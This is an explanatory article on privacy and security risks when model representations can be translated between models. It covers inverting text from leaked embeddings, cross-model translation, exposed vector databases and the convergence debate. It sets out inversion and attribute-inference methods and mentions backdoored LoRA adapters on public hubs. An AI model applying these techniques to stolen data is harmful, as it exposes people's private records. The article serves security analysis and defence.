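# Security risks when the internal representations of AI models can be translated into one another

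## What can leak from a model, and why similarity between models matters

A model that handles text or images turns each input into one or more vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. These vectors are the model's representation of the input. Two models from different developers will represent the same sentence with quite different numbers, but sentences that are close together in one model are often close together in the other. If someone can use this similarity to translate one model's vectors into another's, they may be able to read material leaked from one system with the help of a different system, and a tool built to manipulate one model may work on another.

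The objects at stake are embeddings, activations and adapters, and all three turn up in a quite ordinary piece of software.

### One sentence on its way through a system

Suppose a clinic keeps its notes in a system that answers questions from staff, and one note reads "Patient reports chest pain since Tuesday." An embedding model, or encoder, turns the whole note into an embedding, a single vector whose length depends on the model and not on the text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) compares encoders including GTR-base, which produces 768 numbers, Mistral's mistral-embed, which produces 1,024, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536.

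Developers train encoders to put texts of similar meaning near each other, as Morris and colleagues explain in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). The clinic's system saves the note's embedding in a vector database, which it can search by closeness. When a doctor asks "Who has had heart trouble this week?", the same encoder embeds the question, the database finds the nearest stored vectors, and the system fetches the matching notes. The chest-pain note comes up even though it shares no words with the question.

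The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1) the products add up to 4 and each length is √5, which gives 4/5, or 0.8.

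The system now pastes the note into the prompt of a language model, which writes the answer. The language model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, computing a new vector, called an activation, for every token at every layer. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) describes one layer's activations for a text of L tokens as a table with L rows and D columns, where D is the width of the model. At a width of 4,096, the seven or so tokens of the note produce nearly 29,000 numbers per layer. The note's embedding has about a thousand numbers in total, and would have the same number if the note were a page long. Language models also keep a key-value cache, which holds two more vectors per token at each layer. The model computes these vectors from the activations and reuses them while it writes the rest of its answer.

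Perhaps the clinic also wants answers in its own house style. It could retrain the language model, but that means storing a second copy of every weight. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour and leaves the original weights alone. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Take one weight matrix W of the base model, with d rows and k columns. Training freezes W and learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W, so that an input x to that layer gives

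h = Wx + BAx

A low-rank adapter leaves a model's original weight matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two smaller matrices, B and A, scaled by a constant. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 between them. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices and reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

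An adapter shifts the activations that the model computes for every input, rather than encoding any particular input. Training fits the adapter to one particular W.

### How outsiders come by them

Many organisations store their embeddings in a vector database hosted by another company. Morris and colleagues note that the data owner sends the host the embeddings but not the text. The code editor Cursor, for example, uses an outside firm to store embeddings of its customers' code. According to Cursor's security page, its servers split the code into chunks, embed them, and store the vectors with the firm, along with line numbers and obscured file names. A search returns only the location of the nearest chunks, and the editor then reads the code from the customer's own machine. For users in privacy mode, neither Cursor nor the outside firm stores any readable code.

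Such a store can leak through a curious host or a break-in, the two cases in the threat model of *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026). It can also leak through carelessness. In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 databases running the open-source program Chroma that anyone could reach over the internet. Chroma does not require a login by default, and 406 of the databases returned data without one, though most of the 406 held little beyond experiments. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) described a flaw that let people run their own code on a ChromaDB server without logging in, so requiring a login would not always have helped.

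These incidents need careful interpretation because Chroma databases commonly hold the documents as well as the vectors. Orca Security searched for exposed databases on several platforms and found personal data, credentials and medical records in them. Inversion means reconstructing an input from its representation, so a thief who already has the text gains nothing from it. It matters for systems like Cursor's, which store vectors and text separately.

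Activations leave the machine in fewer settings. One is split inference, in which a phone or laptop runs the first few layers of a language model and sends the resulting activations to a server that runs the rest. Fan and Wang question the designers' view that this improves privacy by keeping the raw text on the device. Large services have also begun to divide the work on a single request among several machines. As *KVServe* (2026) describes, this means sending large amounts of internal state, in the form of the key-value cache, over a network instead of keeping it inside one processor. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reports that providers typically encrypt their traffic with users but almost always process, send and store the cache in plaintext. An outsider would normally need an accomplice or an earlier break-in to reach a provider's internal network, whereas the server in split inference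 receives the activations as part of its normal operation.

Most adapters don't have to leak, because people publish them. Hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters from the community, and users often merge them into a model after little more than a quick check, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). No institution reviews the files, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that hidden malicious behaviour is hard to spot by looking at the weights. So the usual worry about a shared adapter is that it could bring such behaviour into a system, although a private adapter can be stolen like any other file.

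### What else the outsider has

How much an outsider can learn from a copied vector depends on what else he has. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) defines embedding inversion as reconstructing a text from its embedding with black-box access to the encoder, which means the outsider can submit any text and see its vector but cannot look inside the encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less. Its outsider has a set of vectors from an unknown encoder that he cannot query, a different encoder of his own, and only general knowledge of the hidden documents, such as that they are English text.

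| The outsider holds | How that could come about | What it permits | A study that assumes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors alone | Copied database, private or unknown encoder | Comparing the vectors with one another; more requires translation into a known model's space | Jha and colleagues |
| Vectors and some text-vector pairs | A leak that includes part of the text | Training a model to predict text from vectors | Elaasar and Lopes (who allow queries too) |
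| Vectors and query access to the encoder | Encoder on sale through a public interface | Embedding a guess and comparing it with the leaked vector | Zhang and colleagues |
| Representations and the model's weights | Openly released model, or the server in split inference | Running the model and computing how each output changes with its input | Fan and Wang |

Each row of the table includes the access described in the rows above it. Someone with the weights can run the model, and someone who can query an encoder can make as many pairs of texts and embeddings as their budget allows. Query access also lets an outsider check guesses. Morris and colleagues point out that if a guessed text produces exactly the leaked vector, the outsider can be confident that the guess is right, because different texts very rarely share an embedding. Someone who has only the vectors can't run this check, and may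 not be able to tell an accurate reconstruction from one that is plausible but wrong.

### The assumption that vectors are meaningless on their own

Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that an outsider who can query an encoder can recover text from its embeddings. Engineers have commonly treated embeddings as "privacy-preserving by construction", in the words of Elaasar and Lopes, on the assumption that a vector keeps the gist of a text but discards the wording. Even after the 2023 paper, people still held the weaker belief that embeddings are useless to anyone who lacks the model that made them.

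Cursor reasons roughly along these lines on its security page, which Willison (2025) quotes. It says that current attacks depend on access to the model and on short strings embedded in big vectors, which would make an attack on its store "somewhat difficult". But it concedes that an intruder could definitely learn things about the indexed code.

The weaker version has a sound geometric basis. The axes of an embedding space have no fixed meaning, and training can leave them pointing in any direction. Suppose a second encoder gives the two texts from the earlier example the vectors (−2, 1) and (−1, 2), which are the original vectors rotated by a quarter turn. Their cosine within the second model is still 0.8, but the cosine between the first text's vectors in the two models is 0. Real encoders behave similarly. For pairs of encoders built on different underlying language models, Jha and colleagues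 measured average cosines between −0.03 and 0.04 for the same text. Picking the nearest vector in the other space found the right counterpart no more often than chance.

Their measurements also show that the assumption can fail even without translation. Three of their encoders descend from the same language model, BERT. Between those three, the average cosine similarity of untranslated vectors ranged from 0.38 to 0.68, and the nearest vector among 8,192 candidates was the right counterpart at least 99 percent of the time. For these encoders, an outsider could do without the original model if he had one of the other two.

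Keeping the encoder on one's own machines is weaker protection than it looks, as *Transform Before You Query* (2025) points out, citing Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Only the work of Jha and colleagues applies to a secret encoder, because the method of Zhang and colleagues still needs to query the encoder. An outsider can do that if a company runs a publicly available model locally, by running the same model. Some firms no longer rely on embeddings being hard to reverse. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, describes a strategy that instead tries to keep attackers from obtaining the embeddings.

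### The argument in four premises

The quarter turn hides the meaning of a vector from anyone who compares the raw numbers, but it leaves every relation among the vectors intact, and an outsider who worked out the turn could undo it. The case for a security risk generalises from there:

1. Different models arrange the same inputs similarly.
2. An outsider can undo the remaining difference with data that an outsider could have.
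3. What survives translation is enough to reveal data or change behaviour.
4. The outsider can obtain the leaked object or reach the receiving system, meaning the model to which he carries a vector, an adapter or an attack.

A well-known argument for the first premise is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that the representations of modern neural networks are converging. The risk does not require complete convergence. Even complete convergence would not establish the second premise, because with only two texts and no known pairs, an outsider could not tell which vector in one model corresponds to which in the other. Swapping the two vectors leaves their cosine at 0.8, but a single known pair would be enough to match them. Thousands of texts form a less regular pattern that fewer maps fit, so unpaired vectors might be enough, and Jha and colleagues built their translation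 method, vec2vec, on that hope. Experiments have to determine how much data is needed.

How good a translation must be for the third premise to hold depends on the secret. It may harm a patient if someone learns that a note concerns heart disease, even if they recover none of its words. A recovered password, however, is useless if one character is wrong. Experiments on inversion generally assume the fourth premise, and the evidence for it comes from surveys and incident reports like those above.

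If the outsider already knows the encoder and can query it, the attack does not depend on the first two premises, because there is nothing to translate. Successfully inverting a known encoder is good evidence that embeddings contain recoverable text, but no evidence that similarity between models adds to the danger.

### Reading data and changing behaviour

The third premise combines exposure of data, a failure of confidentiality, with manipulation of a system, a failure of integrity. Security specialists treat these harms separately. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, distinguishes inversion from data poisoning in its entry *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows that the category is still on the 2026 list. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) also distinguishes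 inversion, which reveals stored data, from tampering with an encoder or planting documents, which changes the records a search returns.

To read stolen data, an outsider translates the victim's vectors into those of his own model, where he can work offline indefinitely and try again when better methods appear. Manipulating a system requires translation in the opposite direction, because he develops the attack on his own model and then transfers it to the victim's. He therefore needs access to the victim's system, which a copy of its database does not give him. Some manipulation requires no similarity between models. UpGuard demonstrated that anyone who can write to an open database can replace its correct documents with misleading ones.

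Translated embeddings also tolerate more error than transplanted adapters do. A translated embedding that is only close to the correct one still reveals the topic of the text. A transplanted adapter has to produce a particular behaviour in the receiving model. Its matrices B and A fit only if that model's weight matrices have the same dimensions as the original's, and the directions that BA changes must also have the same function in both models.

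## How similar different models' representations are

The first premise, that different models arrange the same inputs similarly, covers three claims. The first is that two models have similar geometry, so texts close together in one are close together in the other. The second is that a known kind of transformation, such as a rotation, maps one model's vectors onto the other's. The third is that models are becoming more alike as developers make them larger and more capable. Most of the published argument is about the third claim, but an outsider with stolen vectors depends on the second.

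### Three texts in two models

Suppose we add a third text to the earlier quarter-turn example, so that model A gives the three texts the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and model B gives them the same vectors turned by 90 degrees.

| Text | Vector in model A | Vector in model B | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Second | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
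| Third | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

As before, the turn leaves the cosines within each model unchanged at 0.8 between the first and second texts, 0.6 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third. Comparing the raw vectors across the models could mislead someone, because A's vector for the third text is the same as B's vector for the first.

The second claim is about undoing the turn. Someone who knows both models' vectors for the first and third texts can work out that the map sends (x, y) to (−y, x). Applying it to A's vector for the second text correctly gives (−0.6, 0.8), although that text wasn't used to find the map. A translation is useful to an outsider only if it works on new texts.

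If all the dot products within one model equal those within the other, there is always a map that translates one model's vectors into the other's. This map is orthogonal, meaning that it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Its matrix Q, for which QᵀQ is the identity, preserves every length and angle. Translation can still be possible when the dot products differ. If model B also stretched one axis tenfold, many texts would change their nearest neighbours, but anyone who knew about the stretch could divide the values on that axis by ten. A low similarity score therefore doesn't prove that vectors are safe from translation.

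### Two scores and what they leave out

Researchers mostly rely on two scores, and for both they first run the same n inputs through both models. For mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), they list the k inputs nearest to input i in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and average the share of entries that the two lists have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The score is 1 if all the lists match. For unrelated models, the expected score is k/(n − 1), which is just under 0.01 for ten neighbours (k) among 1,024 inputs (n). mKNN ignores how far away the neighbours are, their order within the list, and any inputs outside the list.

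Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairs of inputs at once. Researchers subtract each model's average vector from all its vectors, then fill a table K with the dot product of every pair of inputs. The linear version of the score is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) / √(Σᵢⱼ K_A(i,j)² · Σᵢⱼ K_B(i,j)²)

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as two long lists of numbers. It doesn't change if a model's vectors are rotated or all multiplied by the same factor. The largest entries affect the result most, so CKA mostly reflects the few directions in which the inputs vary most and is poor at capturing fine distinctions between close neighbours.

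Models A and B get 1 on both scores. A third model, C, spreads the three texts almost evenly around a circle, at 0, 119 and 239 degrees. Each text keeps the nearest neighbour it had in model A, so mKNN with k = 1 is still 1. But the cosines are now −0.48, −0.50 and −0.52, CKA between A and C is only about 0.75, and no rotation can turn A into C.

Both scores can be used to judge how plausible it is that different models' representations are similar enough to translate, but neither provides a map for translating them. Both scores require the same inputs in both models, so a thief who has only the vectors from an unknown encoder could not compute either one.

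### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) popularized the claim that different models' representations are growing more similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they conjectured that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as text or images) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of an ideal reality.

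Huh and colleagues based their case partly on earlier work on "stitching". Lenc and Vedaldi had shown in 2015 that a simple trained map could connect the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, and that the combined network still performed well. Huh and colleagues added two experiments. In the first, they grouped 78 vision models by performance on a standard set of tasks and measured mKNN within each group. Representations were more similar among the strong models than among the weak ones.

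The second experiment compared vision models with language models, which have no kind of input in common. Huh and colleagues gave Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then checked whether each image's neighbours matched its caption's neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, about sixteen times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. The researchers left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

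They proposed three causes:

- A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from than a model that does few.
- If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to come close to it.
- Training favours simple solutions, and may do so more strongly in larger models, which would steer them away from needlessly different ones.

They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised case. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur together from pairs that do not. Under their assumptions, the dot product of its representations of two observations a and b equals, up to a constant, log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], which measures how much more often a and b occur together than by chance. If every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for images as for text. An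 image learner and a text learner then produce the same dot products, so their representations differ only by an orthogonal map. Real captions leave out most of what is in an image, so the argument does not strictly apply to them, but more detailed captions did give higher overlap, which is consistent with it.

An outsider needs only similar internal structure to translate between models' representations, even if that similarity does not show that the models represent a single underlying reality, as Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

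### Correcting the scores for chance

The first major challenge to the evidence was statistical. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. First, their representations are wider, and CKA is above zero even for unrelated vectors, by an amount that grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Second, they have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

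Their remedy, calibration, starts by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. The researchers repeat this many times and take as their threshold τ the level that only about 5 percent of scores exceed. They then rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, they also take the best over all pairs in each shuffle.

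Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. If the whole geometry converged, neighbourhoods would too, but neighbourhoods can converge without the rest of the geometry, as model C illustrates.

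In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction could itself have removed the trend. The chance level for mKNN is the same at every pair of layers, but for CKA it varies, because it is the geometric mean of the two layers' effective numbers of dimensions, divided by n − 1. When researchers calibrate a maximum over layers, the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that produced the best real score.

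If a small model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.55 against a threshold of 0.35, the raw score rises with size but the calibrated score falls from 0.38 to 0.31. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real model families. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

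| Family of language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end. They conclude that convergence of the global geometry remains an open question.

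The reply has its own weaknesses. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. When Shi and colleagues followed the original procedure, which clips extreme values before scaling every vector to length 1, the trends for BLOOMZ at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour trend, which both sides accept, may therefore be less reliable than it seems.

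Calibration also doesn't correct for similarity that exists without training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then did the same with untrained copies whose weights were random. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained ones. Their neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 against 0.435. With five neighbours among 800 problems, chance would give less than 0.01, so the untrained models did arrange the problems similarly. Shuffling would not remove this similarity, because it depends on both models receiving the same problem.

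Usama and Chang infer that much of the measured convergence comes from shared architecture and that training makes models' representations less similar. Random networks have learned nothing about the texts, so a high CKA is weak evidence that two models share learned meaning. An outsider could still exploit a usable similarity, whatever its source.

In the same study, similarity depended heavily on the layer. Usama and Chang used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, to detect whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the probe could first do this and 0.274 in the layers after that point. But elsewhere in the paper they give 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop is unclear.

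### Neighbours, trees and distances

The studies disagree partly because they test different things. Shi and colleagues rank the tests by strength, calling one stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. The strongest test requires two models to agree on all distances. The next requires agreement only up to a common scale, as a perfect CKA score does, and the one after that requires agreement only on the order of all distances from smallest to largest. Below that, the ranking splits into branches, one of which leads to the neighbour lists that mKNN compares. The main evidence for the Platonic claim comes from mKNN, which is near the bottom of this ranking, although the claim itself belongs at the top.

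The other branch leads to the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to argue that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. In the same 204 pairs of models, the share of links that the two models' trees had in common generally grew with model size, even after calibration. This share also had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN.

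That close match may mostly reflect shared nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of those the trees had in common. Tree overlap therefore adds little evidence about global structure.

The more informative test by You and colleagues compared distances as well as neighbours. They put the two models' distances on a common scale, then gave each shared neighbour less credit the more its distance differed between the models. The weight was exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / t), where a smaller t is stricter. With t = 0.1, a mismatch of about 10 percent cuts the credit to just over a third, and neighbour overlap fell to 39.2 percent of its original value. With t = 0.01, a mismatch of 1 percent has the same effect, and only 5.8 percent of the overlap remained. The figures for trees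 were similar, at 34.9 and 5.5 percent.

Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that distances between shared neighbours typically differ by roughly 10 to 15 percent. That rules out an exact rotation between vision and language models, but not a rough translation.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes an explanation for why models might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In this account, every input has a few attributes, and a model represents the input as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each attribute. The attributes belong to the input, so they are the same for all models. The weights and vectors depend on the model, and limited training data adds noise. Two inputs that share many attributes are close together in any good model, but how close depends on that model's weights.

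Their account predicts that removing some of what is specific to each model should increase the similarity. Subtracting the average vector and scaling each vector to length 1 did consistently raise the scores. Bangachev and colleagues also found that common English words matched better across models than rare ones, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the word's frequency. They tested single words rather than documents. If the pattern also holds for documents, translation would work worst on unusual surnames, drug names and account numbers, which are often the sensitive part of a leaked text.

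### Text with text, and text with images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing language models with vision models. That comparison is a demanding test of whether models converge on a shared representation of reality, but it is an odd way to assess the security of text embeddings, where both models would normally be text models.

The measured similarity between vision and language models depends heavily on the size of the collection used to test it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Back into Plato's Cave* that 1,024 images were too few to reveal fine distinctions. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only one other car near it, so its caption's nearest neighbour will be that same car. In a collection of millions, the vision model may match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches the caption to one about the same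 make. With ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 images to 0.008 on 15 million. The overlap stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew in step with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Overlap fell much less between models with the same kind of input, remaining between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. One of these pairs was two sizes of the same language model, OpenLLaMA, so the range is not a fair estimate for unrelated text models. Better evidence comes from a test in which Koepke and colleagues gave detailed image captions to six language models from several families. They compared how each model ordered the distances between captions of the same kind of object, and found rank correlations between 0.94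 and 0.98. Vision models from different families reached about 0.82 on a similar comparison across all images.

Shi and colleagues argue that the fall for text and images is at least partly a matter of scale, because an input's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger collection, which makes comparing them a finer test. Their own measurements, on collections of 256 to 16,384 images, still show the same ranking of pairs. The slopes they report imply that a collection ten times larger would leave about 27 percent of the overlap between vision and language models, 62 percent between two vision models, and 98 percent between two copies of the language model Pythia that differed only in their random starting point. Unrelated models would keep 10 percent of their overlap.

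Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued. They compared 55 language models, including recent ones, with the same vision model. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two older benchmarks of language prediction and common sense, the trend partly continued. So, at least by this measure, more capable language models have not kept growing steadily more similar to vision models.

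### Maps between particular models

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) tests the second claim directly, which none of these scores does. It studies CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA, three families of models that embed images and captions in one space. Training gives matching images and captions a high dot product and mismatched ones a low dot product. Rotating all of a model's vectors together changes none of these products, so two such models can end up rotated relative to each other, as A and B are.

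The researchers ran the same images through two independently trained models, subtracted each model's average vector and fitted the orthogonal map that best aligned one set of vectors with the other. The map also made the two models' caption vectors match far better, although the researchers had not used captions to fit it. Image vectors translated from one model to the other could be classified about as accurately as the second model's own. A map fitted on one dataset worked on others, and about 30 percent of the data was enough to fit it reliably.

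Gupta and colleagues supported this with a proof. If two models of this type have the same dot products between images and captions on a small set of examples, a single orthogonal map must convert one model's vectors into the other's, for both images and captions. They mention that the result has implications for privacy. The proof is strong evidence for the second claim, but it applies only to models with closely related training objectives, and only someone who can obtain both models' vectors for the same images can use it.

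Language models have a different objective, and the theoretical answer for them is more qualified. A typical language model computes a vector f(x) for the text so far, x, and has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). If a developer multiplied all the text vectors by an invertible matrix and changed the token vectors to compensate, the model would produce exactly the same output. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known converse that if two such models assign identical next-token probabilities for every text, and their vectors extend in every direction of the space, then an invertible linear map relates their representations. The map may stretch as well as rotate, so distances and neighbours can differ.

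Real models never have identical outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly identical outputs can still have dissimilar representations. They constructed pairs of models that are almost certain of the same answer for every input but arrange the groups of inputs belonging to each answer differently. No linear map relates the two models' vectors, however small the difference in outputs. They also found quite dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. On synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. We therefore cannot conclude that two chatbots' activations are easy to translate just because their answers are similar.

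Conversely, two models' representations can differ in geometry even when a simple map relates them. Shi and colleagues trained a small linear network to compress and reconstruct data, starting from different random weights. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs passed their tests on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they used. In theory, though, an invertible linear map relates any two optimal solutions for the same data. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the geometries also match once there were at least 4,096 training examples. Ordinary training choices can therefore determine whether an outsider needs to estimate a rotation or a more general linear map, which has more unknowns.

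### Why the trend matters less than the pair

An attack involves one source model and one receiving model, so its success depends on whether a map between those two exists now, how accurate it is, and what data the outsider needs to find it. The dispute over convergence does not resolve these questions. Two models can be easy to map because they share an ancestor, even if models in general are not converging. The encoders descended from BERT that Jha and colleagues compared needed no map. A rise in similarity between vision and language models, from 0.10 to 0.16 for instance, would be little evidence about two text encoders that already match far more closely.

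Vectors that have already leaked keep the geometry of the model that made them. If future models converge, they will become more like one another, but not necessarily more like an encoder from 2023. Convergence would affect the choice of a new encoder. A company might pick an unusual one in the hope that it will be hard to translate, but that hope becomes less reasonable if all good encoders end up with similar geometry. For now, the company would learn more by fitting maps between its encoder and a few public ones, using texts it can run through all of them, and measuring the error on texts it held back. A small error would show that a good map exists, but not that an outsider could find it without pairs of vectors for the same texts.

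## Recovering text from embeddings when the embedding model is known

An attacker who knows the encoder and can query it doesn't need to translate its vectors. The results of such attacks still matter for the third premise, that translated vectors keep enough information to reveal data. Because translation adds error, a method that can't recover a text from an encoder's own vectors is unlikely to recover it from translated ones.

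### Four grades of disclosure

Inversion can succeed in part. From the embedding of the clinic's note, "Patient reports chest pain since Tuesday", an outsider might learn any of four things:

- Membership: that a text he already has, or suspects, is in the database.
- Attributes: a fact about the text or its author, such as which doctor wrote the note.
- Gist: that a patient has had chest pain for some days.
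- Exact wording: the sentence itself, down to "Tuesday".

Someone who recovers a note's exact wording also has its gist, but may still not know who wrote it, because the note doesn't name its author. Membership, meaning whether a particular text is in the leaked store, is the easiest to determine. An outsider who can query the embedding model embeds the suspected text and looks for an identical vector in the store. This only confirms texts that the outsider can guess word for word, so it suits a circulated memo better than a doctor's free-form note.

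In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) used "membership" differently, to mean whether a text was in the encoder's training data. They scored detection as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so pure guessing scores 0. The score stayed below 0.1 for pairs of neighbouring sentences and reached 0.3 for whole books with many rare words. This leak affects the people whose text trained the encoder, who are usually not the people whose records are in the database.

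Their test of attribute inference is more relevant to a stolen database. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of 10 to 50 sentences by each of several hundred authors, then tested whether it could identify who wrote new sentences. With the encoders that leaked most, it was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of identifying authors by style. Those encoders had learned to put neighbouring sentences from the same book close together, and since neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, the embeddings also captured authorship.

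### Why wording can survive

An embedding can have room for the exact wording of a short text, even though its small size makes it sound plausible that it keeps only the gist. Writing down 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits, while an embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 12,288 bits. This capacity alone doesn't show that an encoder preserves the wording.

Training can encourage an encoder to keep specific details of a text. The encoders that leaked authorship learned by picking a sentence's true neighbour from among about 800 wrong ones. Names, dates and unusual words help with a task like that, and nothing in the training penalises an encoder for keeping them.

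Song and Raghunathan also found that words can be recovered from an embedding even when a direct search for them fails. They scored recovery by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of original words found, here on a scale of 0 to 100. With full access to BERT's weights, they first searched for words whose final-layer embedding matched the target, and scored 0.9. They then fitted a linear map from the final-layer embedding back to the average of the word vectors that enter the network. Searching for words whose average matched the map's output raised the score to about 50.

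Longer texts are harder for the outsider to recover. Many encoders average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so changing one word affects the embedding less when the text is longer. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" alters roughly 1/8 of the average in an eight-token note, but only about 1/128 in a 128-token text. These fractions are approximate because the change also shifts the vectors of the surrounding tokens. The number of possible texts also multiplies with every added token. For a long text, the outsider must therefore distinguish between many slightly different wordings that have nearly the same embedding.

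### From sets of words to sentences

Most outsiders would be able to query the embedding model but wouldn't have its weights. For that case, Song and Raghunathan embedded their own texts and trained a model to predict from each embedding which words the text contained. Their better version scored between 55 and 74 on sentences from books, depending on the encoder. Training it on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the score by only two to five points, so the outsider doesn't need text much like the victim's.

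Knowing which words a sentence contains may not reveal its meaning. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, give the example "Alice likes Bob", whose words also make "Bob likes Alice". In their tests, methods that recover only a set of words mostly recovered common ones like "the" and "to", and found fewer than 3 percent of named entities (names of people, places, organisations and the like).

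Li and colleagues trained a language model to write out the whole sentence from its embedding, an approach called generative inversion. The model receives the embedding in place of a first token and learns to reproduce the original text, choosing each word based on the embedding and the words so far. It recovered about 40 percent of named entities in casual conversations and about 15 percent in questions drawn from Wikipedia. When one question was about the population of Fresno in 2010, most of the reconstructions were about the population of "the city", and seven out of ten missed the name. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) repeated the experiments and confirmed that the method outperforms the earlier ones.

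Fluent output could come from the language model guessing likely sentences rather than decoding the embedding. Li and colleagues tested this by giving a language model the first word of each sentence and the conversation before it, but no embedding. It recovered about 23 percent of the words. Their method, given the embedding but no conversation, recovered 60 to 72 percent, so most of the words it recovered came from the embedding.

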